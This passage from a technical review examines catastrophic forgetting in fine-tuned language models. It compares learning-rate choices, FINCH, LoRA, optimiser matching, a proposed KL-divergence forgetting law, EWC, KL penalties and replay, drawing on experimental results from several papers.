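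The pattern also held in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Joshi and colleagues again found runs with similar gains and very different drops, and well-tuned SFT was competitive on chemistry and tool use. SDFT still did better on the bar exam, with a gain of 24.6 and a drop of 3.0, compared with 19.9 and 5.3 for SFT.

Testing nine old abilities for every combination of settings takes many evaluations, but two shortcuts worked fairly well. The first was to use only three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, which led to the same choices as all nine on tool use and the bar exam. The second was a simple search that starts with the smallest batch, lowers the learning rate if old abilities drop by more than 2 points, and raises it otherwise. The search tried only 4 of the 21 SFT settings per task and found the best one for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam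 was 2.7 points below the best in joint utility. Neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters had moved distinguished the destructive runs, so some testing of old abilities was still necessary.

### Why smaller steps do less damage

It isn't obvious that a lower rate should help at equal gain. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, and let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the loss on the new and the old material. For a very small step, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, give the changes in the two losses as

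$$\Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The old loss rises when the two gradients conflict, meaning their dot product is negative. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MMLU questions it had got wrong, then retested on those it had got right. Among the questions with conflicting gradients, it forgot 36.0% of those in the third with the strongest conflict and 0.9% of those in the third with the weakest.

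In this approximation, halving $\eta$ halves both the learning and the damage. Taking twice as many half-sized steps would give the same result, so a lower rate could reduce the damage only by reducing the learning too.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found an effect of the learning rate that the approximation leaves out. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, on dialogues and compared runs at the same training loss. The runs with higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal activations had also rotated further from those of the original model, and most of the difference arose early in training.

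The researchers then examined individual steps by stopping part of the way along each one. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss fell by less and less as the step got longer. For a step of length $\alpha$, the price of progress is

$$\frac{\alpha}{L(0)-L(\alpha)},$$

where $L(\alpha)$ is the training loss after the step. This ratio rises with $\alpha$. Suppose that a full step rotates the activations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 1 unit, but half of that step already lowers it by 0.75. The full step costs 1 unit of rotation per unit of loss, and the half step costs 0.67. Many short steps can therefore reach the same loss with less disturbance.

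A fine-tuning learning rate that is safe for one model may damage another of the same size. Rofin and colleagues estimated each model's sharpness by adding random noise to its parameters and measuring KL(disturbed || original) between the predictions. Sharper models forgot more at the same fine-tuning learning rate. Models grow sharper late in pretraining, when developers lower the pretraining learning rate. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped at the point where developers lowered that rate.

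The paper recommends the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. Its experiments compare runs at equal training loss, not equal accuracy on new questions, so they explain the mechanism better than they measure the practical trade-off. The paper also treats the link between the lower pretraining learning rate and sharpness as correlational.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

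A constant low rate may be too slow for material the model has never seen. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose small steps while the training loss is high and larger ones as it falls. Under assumptions that keep the network's derivatives bounded, they prove that one update raises the loss on old data by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

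where $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The proof first bounds the change on old data by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. It then shows that the gradient can be no longer than a constant times $\sqrt{L}$. To keep the leading term steady, their method, FINCH, sets

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}}},\ \eta_{\max}\right),$$

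where $\bar{L}$ is a running average of recent losses and $\eta_{\max}$ is a cap. If the average loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the cap first.

FINCH shortens the whole step without changing the relative weights of words in the batch, so an unfamiliar name still contributes most to the update. DFT and similar losses instead reduce the weight of surprising words relative to the others in the same batch.

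The researchers tested this on facts about 200 invented authors, which no model could have known. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors, then the average drop on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| SFT, best target score | 83.5 / 9.6 | 83.3 / 9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 / 1.5 | 69.5 / 1.4 |
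| DFT | 55.8 / 1.1 | 58.8 / 4.2 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / 7.4 | 82.0 / 5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / −0.1 | 84.3 / 1.2 |

The small-rate row is the important control. Prashant and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that kept average forgetting on validation questions under 2 points. At that rate, SFT learned less than half as much as FINCH on Qwen3-4B. So a small learning rate, which worked on MMLU and tool use, did not work for these new facts, at least with the usual schedule, in which the rate rises briefly and then declines.

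Over two models and three tasks, the drops total 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, a reduction of 93%. That figure overstates FINCH's advantage, because the SFT runs are the ones with the best target scores. The comparison with SFT at a small learning rate is more convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from adjusting the learning rate according to the loss. A slow rise in the learning rate that ignored the loss might achieve some of it.

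The theorem is also a loose guide. The loss on a word keeps growing as its probability approaches zero, but the gradient with respect to its logit never exceeds 1 in size, so $\sqrt{L}$ can greatly overstate the gradient. The proof covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW. AdamW rescales gradients, which may be why limiting the gradient's length barely helped. Lowering the limit by a factor of 100 reduced Qwen3-4B's average drop only from 9.6 to 8.3 points.

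### Does LoRA learn less and forget less?

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts what fine-tuning can change. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction,

$$W = W_0 + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can act along at most 16 independent directions, which makes it plausible that LoRA would disturb the model less.

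*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, using the learning rate at which each method learned best. The title leaves open whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with mathematical training data. Using only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the 2024 result. They then swept the learning rates, included checkpoints from the middle of training, and compared the Pareto frontiers. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same on GPT-2, a much smaller model, where higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better frontier. Lowering the learning rate can also make full fine-tuning learn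 less and forget less.

Prashant and colleagues' results look more favourable to LoRA. On the invented authors, it scored about a point lower than full fine-tuning but lost 2.2 points less on Qwen3-4B and 3.7 less on Llama-3-8B. However, they swept the learning rates and kept each method's checkpoint with the best target score, so this is the same kind of comparison as the 2024 one and doesn't contradict the frontiers. In the experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less and still forgot more, so low rank doesn't guarantee better retention.

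Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, found clearer evidence in LoRA's favour, but on a narrower question. They compared six methods that each train a small number of parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and did not include full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on encyclopedia text. LoRA forgot least in four of six mathematics settings and in both coding settings, with competitive task scores. PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest components of the original weights, often forgot more. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on code, the loss had risen by 0.043 with PiSSA and 0.011 with LoRA. But PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher on one of the two coding tests, so even in this comparison the gains were not quite equal.

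They also reviewed 64 papers that had compared such methods. Only seven clearly documented using validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three candidates. Only nine documented repeated runs for both the new method and its main rival. Some recent work is more careful. For example, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training SDFT at five or six rates, to rule out poor tuning of a rival as the reason for a new method's lead.

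### Matching the optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also matters. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each matrix's update across nearly all of its directions. They then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instructions and code with each optimiser, over a range of learning rates. In every case, the optimiser used in pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

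Their explanation starts from the end of pretraining, where the average gradient on the old text is close to zero. For a parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the rise in the old loss is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the old loss curves in each direction. Two changes of equal size can thus do very different amounts of damage. The pretraining optimiser influences which directions are steep, and under simplifying assumptions, updates from the same optimiser tend to avoid them. This is compatible with the conflicting gradients that Yang and colleagues measured, because gradients on individual questions can be large even when they nearly cancel over the whole of the old text.

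## Can forgetting be predicted from how far the model moves on the new task?

Since parameter changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring the change in the model's answers instead, and only on prompts from the new task. According to their "empirical forgetting law", the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{original}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

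over new-task prompts $x$ predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. This would be very convenient. Nobody can test everything that a language model is able to do, whereas the new-task prompts are already at hand, and a developer could track the divergence while training runs. The law is also surprising, because the measurement never touches the abilities that the model might lose.

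### A small network with many right answers

Repeating RL on a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy setup called ParityMNIST. It uses two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). A small three-layer network has ten outputs, each of which stands for a digit from 0 to 9 when the image is from MNIST and a kind of clothing when it is from FashionMNIST. Along with the pixels, the network receives a number that is +1 for a digit and −1 for clothing. The experiment had three steps.

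1. They pretrained the network on 500 images from each collection. For each digit, they drew the training label at random from the five digits of the same parity, so an image of a 4 could come with the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.
2. They fine-tuned the network on digits only. Any even label was correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one.
3. They measured how much accuracy on clothing had fallen, and how far the answers on digits had moved from those of the pretrained network.

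They fine-tuned with GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, and with SFT on several sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. All these labels are correct, but training on them moves the network towards different distributions. They used 15 learning rates, two schedules, one or two passes through the data, and checkpoints from the middle of training, which gave about 500 runs per method.

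When the researchers plotted forgetting on clothing against the divergence on digits, the RL and SFT runs fell along a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The two sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but their runs fell on the same curve. Similarly, the individual updates that changed the answers on digits most also tended to point in the direction that raises the loss on clothing.

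For the language models, the same kind of fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. They may be right, but the scatter would look much the same if forgetting also depended on something other than KL divergence.

They compared the law with other possible predictors on the toy task.

| What the measure compares | $R^2$ |
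|---|---|
| Answers on digits, KL(original \|\| fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| Answers on digits, KL(fine-tuned \|\| original) | 0.93 |
| Answers on digits, total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Answers on digits, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The two directions of KL perform so similarly that the experiment gives little reason to prefer one. The gap between KL and the weight measures is much larger. One weight measure used old-task data to emphasize the parameters that mattered for the old task, but still reached only 0.58.

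Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the popular idea that RL causes less forgetting because it changes only a few parameters. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small updates. In a finer format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed just as well. Their comparison of possible predictors of forgetting omits an obvious one, the KL divergence on the clothing images themselves. Developers can't measure this for everything a language model knows, but it could have been measured in the toy experiment.

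### Labels that make SFT forget less than RL

A tight curve doesn't prove that the divergence causes the forgetting, since a higher learning rate, for example, could increase both. The oracle labelling is a better test because it changes the divergence deliberately.

For each digit image, Shenfeld and colleagues kept only the pretrained network's probabilities for digits of the correct parity and rescaled them to sum to one. As in the earlier four-answer example, this gives the perfectly accurate distribution nearest to the network's original one. They then drew training labels from it and ran ordinary SFT.

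Suppose that the pretrained network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The oracle labels then give each even digit 0.2. A network that fits them perfectly has moved by a KL(fine-tuned || original) of $\ln(0.2/0.18) \approx 0.11$. Fitting an even mixture of 0 and 4 moves it by $\ln(0.5/0.18) \approx 1.02$, and fitting the label 0 every time moves it by $\ln(1/0.18) \approx 1.71$. (The opposite direction of KL is again infinite at perfect accuracy.)

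If the law is right, SFT on the oracle labels should forget less than SFT on the other labels. It might also forget less than RL, which tends to stay close to the original model but isn't guaranteed to find the nearest solution. SFT on the oracle labels did have the best trade-off of any method, including RL.

This is the strongest evidence for the law. Changing only the choice among correct labels reversed the ranking of SFT and RL, as the law predicted. The network, the images and the SFT loss stayed the same.

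This experiment still does not isolate KL as the cause. The oracle labels are nearly the same as the random labels from pretraining, so the network has little left to learn from them and the updates to its shared parameters are small. Any quantity that grows with the size of those updates would have predicted the same winner. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old knowledge.

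### Mixed results on language models

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smallest models. They estimated KL(original || fine-tuned) from 100 new-task examples per run. Self-SFT is their method of training on correct answers that the original model wrote. Each cell gives the divergence, then the drop in percentage points.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
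| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, which is what the law predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the run with the larger divergence forgot less in four rows out of six. (In one of the four, Llama on Countdown, the drops differ by only about a point.)

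Over all 18 runs, the correlation between divergence and drop is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Pooling the tasks probably understates how well the law holds. Divergences on Countdown are many times those on the other tasks, perhaps because they add up over long answers. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama by 70.6 with no average loss, while Self-SFT on MMLU moved Qwen by only 3.0 and lowered its average by 14 points. These differences between tasks are compatible with a law that holds separately for each task, but the four reversed rows are still evidence against such a law.

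In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (February 2026), Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal tested the law on models that had to absorb new documents. The documents came from KUP, a corpus of 5,000 invented news passages that contradict the models' existing knowledge, and BioASQ, a corpus of 3,226 biomedical documents. For one Llama and one Qwen model, they compared the KL divergence per token on the training documents with the performance losses on instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics.

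On KUP, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. On BioASQ, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, and the other was 0.39. A negative correlation means models that moved further forgot less.

Each of these correlations uses only six fine-tuned models, which Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that the relationship ever reverses, but better evidence that it is loose. If the divergence explained 96% of the variation here, as it did in ParityMNIST, the correlations would be around 0.98, and six points would very probably have been enough to show it.

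In May 2026, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues published *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, which appears to contradict the law directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and then looked for its circuit, the set of internal components that a behaviour depends on. They considered only attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They replaced the activity of some heads with the same heads' activity on an altered question, such as one with the answer options swapped, and searched for a small set of heads for which this changed the answer.

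The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The RL model's circuit kept about 68% of them and the SFT model's about 52%. The RL model also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL(original || fine-tuned) was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserved circuits may explain retention better than how close a model's outputs stay to the original's.

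The study has serious problems as a test of the law, though. They describe the divergence as measured on the tests of old abilities, whereas the law concerns new-task prompts, and they report no values for it. The RL run started from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points. RL also adapted to the chemistry task more slowly, which could account for some of the retention. They looked for the circuit using chemistry questions, so the 68% applies to the circuit for the new task, which may differ from those for the old tasks. The study covers only one model, and its explanation is an interesting hypothesis for now.

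### Equal on the new task, different on the old

Even a perfect fit in every experiment would leave a gap in the argument. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one model in two ways, giving models A and B. The new task consists of one chemistry question, and the only old prompt is "What is 7 × 8?" The table gives the probability of the correct answer, with the rest on one wrong answer.

| Prompt | Original | Model A | Model B |
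|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry question (new) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 × 8 (old) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

On the chemistry question, KL(original || fine-tuned) is 0.51 for both models, so the law predicts equal forgetting. But A has forgotten nothing, while B now gets the multiplication wrong 95% of the time. No calculation on the chemistry question could distinguish the models. On the old prompt, the divergence is zero for A and 2.65 for B.

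Such pairs are possible in real networks. In ParityMNIST, adding hidden units that respond only when the extra input is −1 would change the answers on clothing without changing any on digits. Replay can also produce such a pair. Two runs, one with the KL penalty that Marek and colleagues apply to old text and one without it, could end up with the same answers on the new task but very different amounts of forgetting. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) notes that a KL penalty computed only on the new translation data limits movement on translation prompts but does not constrain it on any others.

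For the divergence on old prompts, there is a guarantee. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

$$|\text{change in old-task score}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL(original || fine-tuned) per token on old prompts, along answers that the original model writes. With scores between 0 and 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 per token, the score can change by at most 0.22. The bound is loose, partly because a model can change its wording a great deal and still be right. It also needs the old prompts, which the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

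Closing the gap takes an assumption about how the two tasks share parameters. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the divergence on any set of prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the answers to those prompts are to a change in each direction. Suppose that, for every change that training actually makes,

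$$\Delta\theta^{\top} F_{\text{old}}\,\Delta\theta \le c\;\Delta\theta^{\top} F_{\text{new}}\,\Delta\theta$$

for some fixed number $c$. Then the divergence on old prompts is at most $c$ times the divergence on new ones, and the bound above limits forgetting. In plain terms, training must be unable to disturb the old answers much without also disturbing the new-task answers. To predict the amount of forgetting, and not merely limit it, the ratio between the two disturbances must also be roughly the same for every method and setting.

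Movement on the new task could plausibly predict forgetting in a small network where digits and clothing share the hidden units and outputs. It is less obvious that it would predict whether a large model learning chemistry loses its ability to write code. Luo and colleagues conclude that divergence on the current task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are sufficiently similar. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) examines the same issue using the overlap between the two tasks' tangent kernels, which measure how similarly the outputs for different inputs respond to parameter changes.

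Fine-tuning also moves the parameters too far for small-change approximations to be reliable. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) estimated how small parameter changes would affect a model's preference for the correct answer to each of a set of facts. Their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998 on changes they hadn't used for the estimates. But five predictions of forgetting based on these estimates failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, losing a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any they had checked.

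Su and Zhang also prove that two systems can behave identically near the starting point and still differ by any amount in the probability of a later event. They found a bound on the probability of forgetting that held in all 112 conditions they tested, but it covers only some of the facts, and they had to probe each of those facts directly to compute it.

### Where the law is useful

The law works best as a warning that takes little computation when a developer compares runs of one model on one task. In each row of Chen and colleagues' results, a roughly tenfold or larger difference in divergence between GRPO and SFT came with a large difference in forgetting, except for Qwen on IFEval, where even SFT lost only 6.2 points. A sharp rise in divergence is therefore a good reason to stop and test old abilities, but a small difference between two runs doesn't justify preferring one of them. Divergences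 from different tasks shouldn't be compared at all.

A single number also cannot indicate which abilities are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a better guide is how much the model had gained from post-training on each ability. Post-training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on instruction following, mathematics and code by more than 22 points each, and its scores on four other tests by less than 5. Fine-tuning on the invented news then lowered its scores by between 9 and 25 points on those three skills and by less than 5 on each of the other tests. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for another. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained model's score, which inflates the correlation somewhat, but the pattern suggests that recently trained behaviour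 is the most fragile.

Some later theory relies on the law. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that a self-distillation teacher causes extra forgetting, but they explicitly assume the link between distance and forgetting, so their conclusion about forgetting is only as reliable as that link.

Luo and colleagues trained models with GRPO on a sequence of five visual reasoning tasks and added a penalty, KL(model || old model) on the current task's prompts, to keep the divergence on the new task small. Across three model sizes, the penalty consistently reduced learning but did not consistently improve the final scores. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered average accuracy just after each task from 59.3% to 58.7% and raised average accuracy at the end of the sequence from 48.5% to 52.2%.

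## Does penalising change, or rehearsing old behaviour, remove the tradeoff?

Fine-tuning can change more than a model's answers on the new task show, so researchers often add a term to the objective to specify what to preserve. The term can penalise changes to the parameters, penalise changes to the answers on the new data, or add old text to the training data, which is called replay. Replay comes closest to removing the tradeoff, and a language model can generate the old text itself. But no added term gives more capacity to a model that has none left, and the replayed text often doesn't cover the skills most at risk.

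### Springs on the parameters

The best-known penalty on parameter changes is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network that has learned task A goes on to task B, EWC minimises

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B, $d_i$ is the distance that parameter $i$ has moved since the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the parameter's own entry in the Fisher information matrix for task A. To estimate it, one computes the gradient of the log-probability of the answers to task A, squares it and averages over examples. The result is large for parameters that strongly affect the old answers.

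Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the parameters that matter more. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0005 if $F_i$ is 0.1.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot earlier tasks. With an equal penalty on changing each parameter, it remembered more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second without forgetting the first. In another experiment, a network trained on ten Atari games in turn never learned to play more than one with plain training, but learned several with EWC.

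After task A, EWC needs only the old parameter values and the $F_i$, not the old data, but it relies on an approximation. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the penalty approximates a requirement that the loss on every old example stay the same. For a small parameter change, the loss on an old example changes by roughly the gradient times the change. Squaring this and averaging over the old examples gives EWC's Fisher matrix. An example the model already gets right with near certainty therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, because its gradient is close to zero.

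EWC also leaves out interactions between parameters. Suppose an old answer depends only on the sum of two parameters, each with an $F_i$ of 1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the answer unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 changes it. A penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix is 0 for the first move and 0.02 for the second, but EWC's penalty is 0.01 for both.

Despite these flaws, the method can still be useful for language models. *GAIN* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new domains, tests EWC on GPT-2 Large, trained with LoRA on a sequence of domains. In the table, lower is better in both columns, and negative forgetting means that performance on earlier domains improved.

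| EWC strength $\lambda$ | Change on the new domain | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

The weakest penalty removed most of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but also reduced learning, and the strongest removed about 40% of the improvement on the new domain.

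### Where the penalty takes its measurements

A KL penalty on the new data adds the average of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{original})$ over the new prompts to the loss. For small parameter changes, this is a quadratic penalty like EWC's, except that the Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the model's answers to the *new* prompts are to those changes. Suppose the new prompts are about chemistry, and a parameter affects multiplication but not chemistry. EWC can penalise changes to that parameter heavily if the old data include multiplication, whereas the KL penalty on the chemistry prompts does not penalise them.

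A KL penalty on old text measures how much the model's predictions on that text have changed. It doesn't rely on an approximation that fails once the parameters have moved far, or assume that the old and new tasks are sensitive to the same parameters. So it is the only one of the three additions that directly constrains the model's behaviour outside the new task. Next-token training on old text also affects that behaviour, but it pulls the model towards the text, which may differ from what the model used to predict.

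In practice, a KL penalty on the new data can still work surprisingly well. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or making up a headline. Each run used LoRA and only 1,000 training examples. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and also tried what they call approximate replay, which is ordinary next-token training on public web text that resembles the unpublished pretraining data.

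Each table cell gives the gain and then the drop, averaged over the four models. The gain is the rise in similarity to the reference answers, in points, from a starting score of about 81 out of 100. The drop is measured on six general benchmarks.

| Replay | No KL penalty | $\beta = 0.001$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 / 15.4 | 2.7 / 8.4 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 0.7 / 0.0 |
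| One web text per training example | 2.4 / 5.4 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 1.5 / −0.1 | 0.4 / −0.2 |

With no replay, a penalty of 0.01 removed over 90% of the forgetting and more than a quarter of the learning. A penalty of 0.1 removed all of the forgetting but nearly three quarters of the learning. The weakest penalty did not reduce learning, and with one replayed text per example it cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.8. Replaying three or seven texts per example lowered this only to 2.0. Replaying one text per example also doubles the computation, whereas the KL penalty adds little overhead with LoRA, because the original model is still available under the added parameters.

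Riemer and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.0001 throughout. A drop of 15.4 points after 1,000 examples suggests this rate was destructive, and a lower one might have removed much of the forgetting without any penalty. The new prompts were instructions in English, like many of the benchmark questions, which probably helped a penalty on those prompts protect the old abilities.

The larger models forgot more. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points in plain fine-tuning and ended up slightly below the score that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before training.

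### Text that the model writes itself

Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data, so they apply the penalty to those outputs. They compared two versions of the replay term in their objective, one using the KL divergence, KL(original || fine-tuned), at each token of the old text and the other using the next-token loss on the same text.

Old data are often unavailable, but a language model can generate a substitute because it was pretrained to imitate its training text. In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter model on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. To prevent this, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and mixed problems and answers sampled from that copy into the training data. The forgetting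 disappeared, even though they had stored no old examples.

In a more realistic test, they pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its loss on the web text rose. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and it worked as well on text the model had generated as on the real pretraining data. Next-token replay led to only slightly more forgetting. They gave replay ten times the weight of the new data and used a low learning rate of 0.00001, both of which favour retention. Each result comes from a single run.

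They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not released the Llama 3 models' pretraining data, and it isn't obvious how to get a chat model to produce similar data. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a text, with no user message. It produced text like that found on the web, such as the title of a clinical trial, the start of an essay on Cinderella and a piece of Python code. For comparison, they also tried substitute data from the public training set of a different model, OLMo 3.

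The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Next-token training on the substitute data caused more forgetting than using no replay.

The KL penalty has zero gradient where fine-tuning has not yet changed the model's predictions, but the next-token loss still has a gradient on every word of the replayed text. Those gradients cancel on average only if the original model wrote the text. Otherwise, the model has to learn a second new distribution while it is learning Verilog. Marek and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation. The KL penalty has an advantage even on text the original model wrote, because it uses that model's whole distribution at each position instead of one sampled word, so its gradients are less noisy.

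Riemer and colleagues, by contrast, found that next-token training on substitute text reduced forgetting by about two thirds. The two experiments differ in the amount of training, the choice of web text and the use of LoRA, and nobody has tested which difference matters. Plain fine-tuning may have done so much damage in Riemer and colleagues' runs that even imperfect substitute text helped. The two groups also disagree about self-generated text. Riemer and colleagues tried it but couldn't get samples varied enough to make a meaningful difference.

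The Verilog result is also narrower than "almost no forgetting" suggests. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense. Joshi and colleagues had found that SFT barely lowered scores on such tests, and that most of the damage appeared when the model had to write something. The replayed text resembled web pages, not conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model still followed instructions or refused harmful requests.

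Replay can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing generic web text into fine-tuning made the target data up to 1.87 times as efficient for models with 150 million parameters. With 8-billion-parameter models, replay improved success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, also report that mixing in some pretraining data can lower the loss on held-out target data, most noticeably in small models. They describe this effect as a form of regularisation. When target data are scarce, a model trained on them repeatedly starts to memorise them, and the old text seems to limit this.

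### When the model is full

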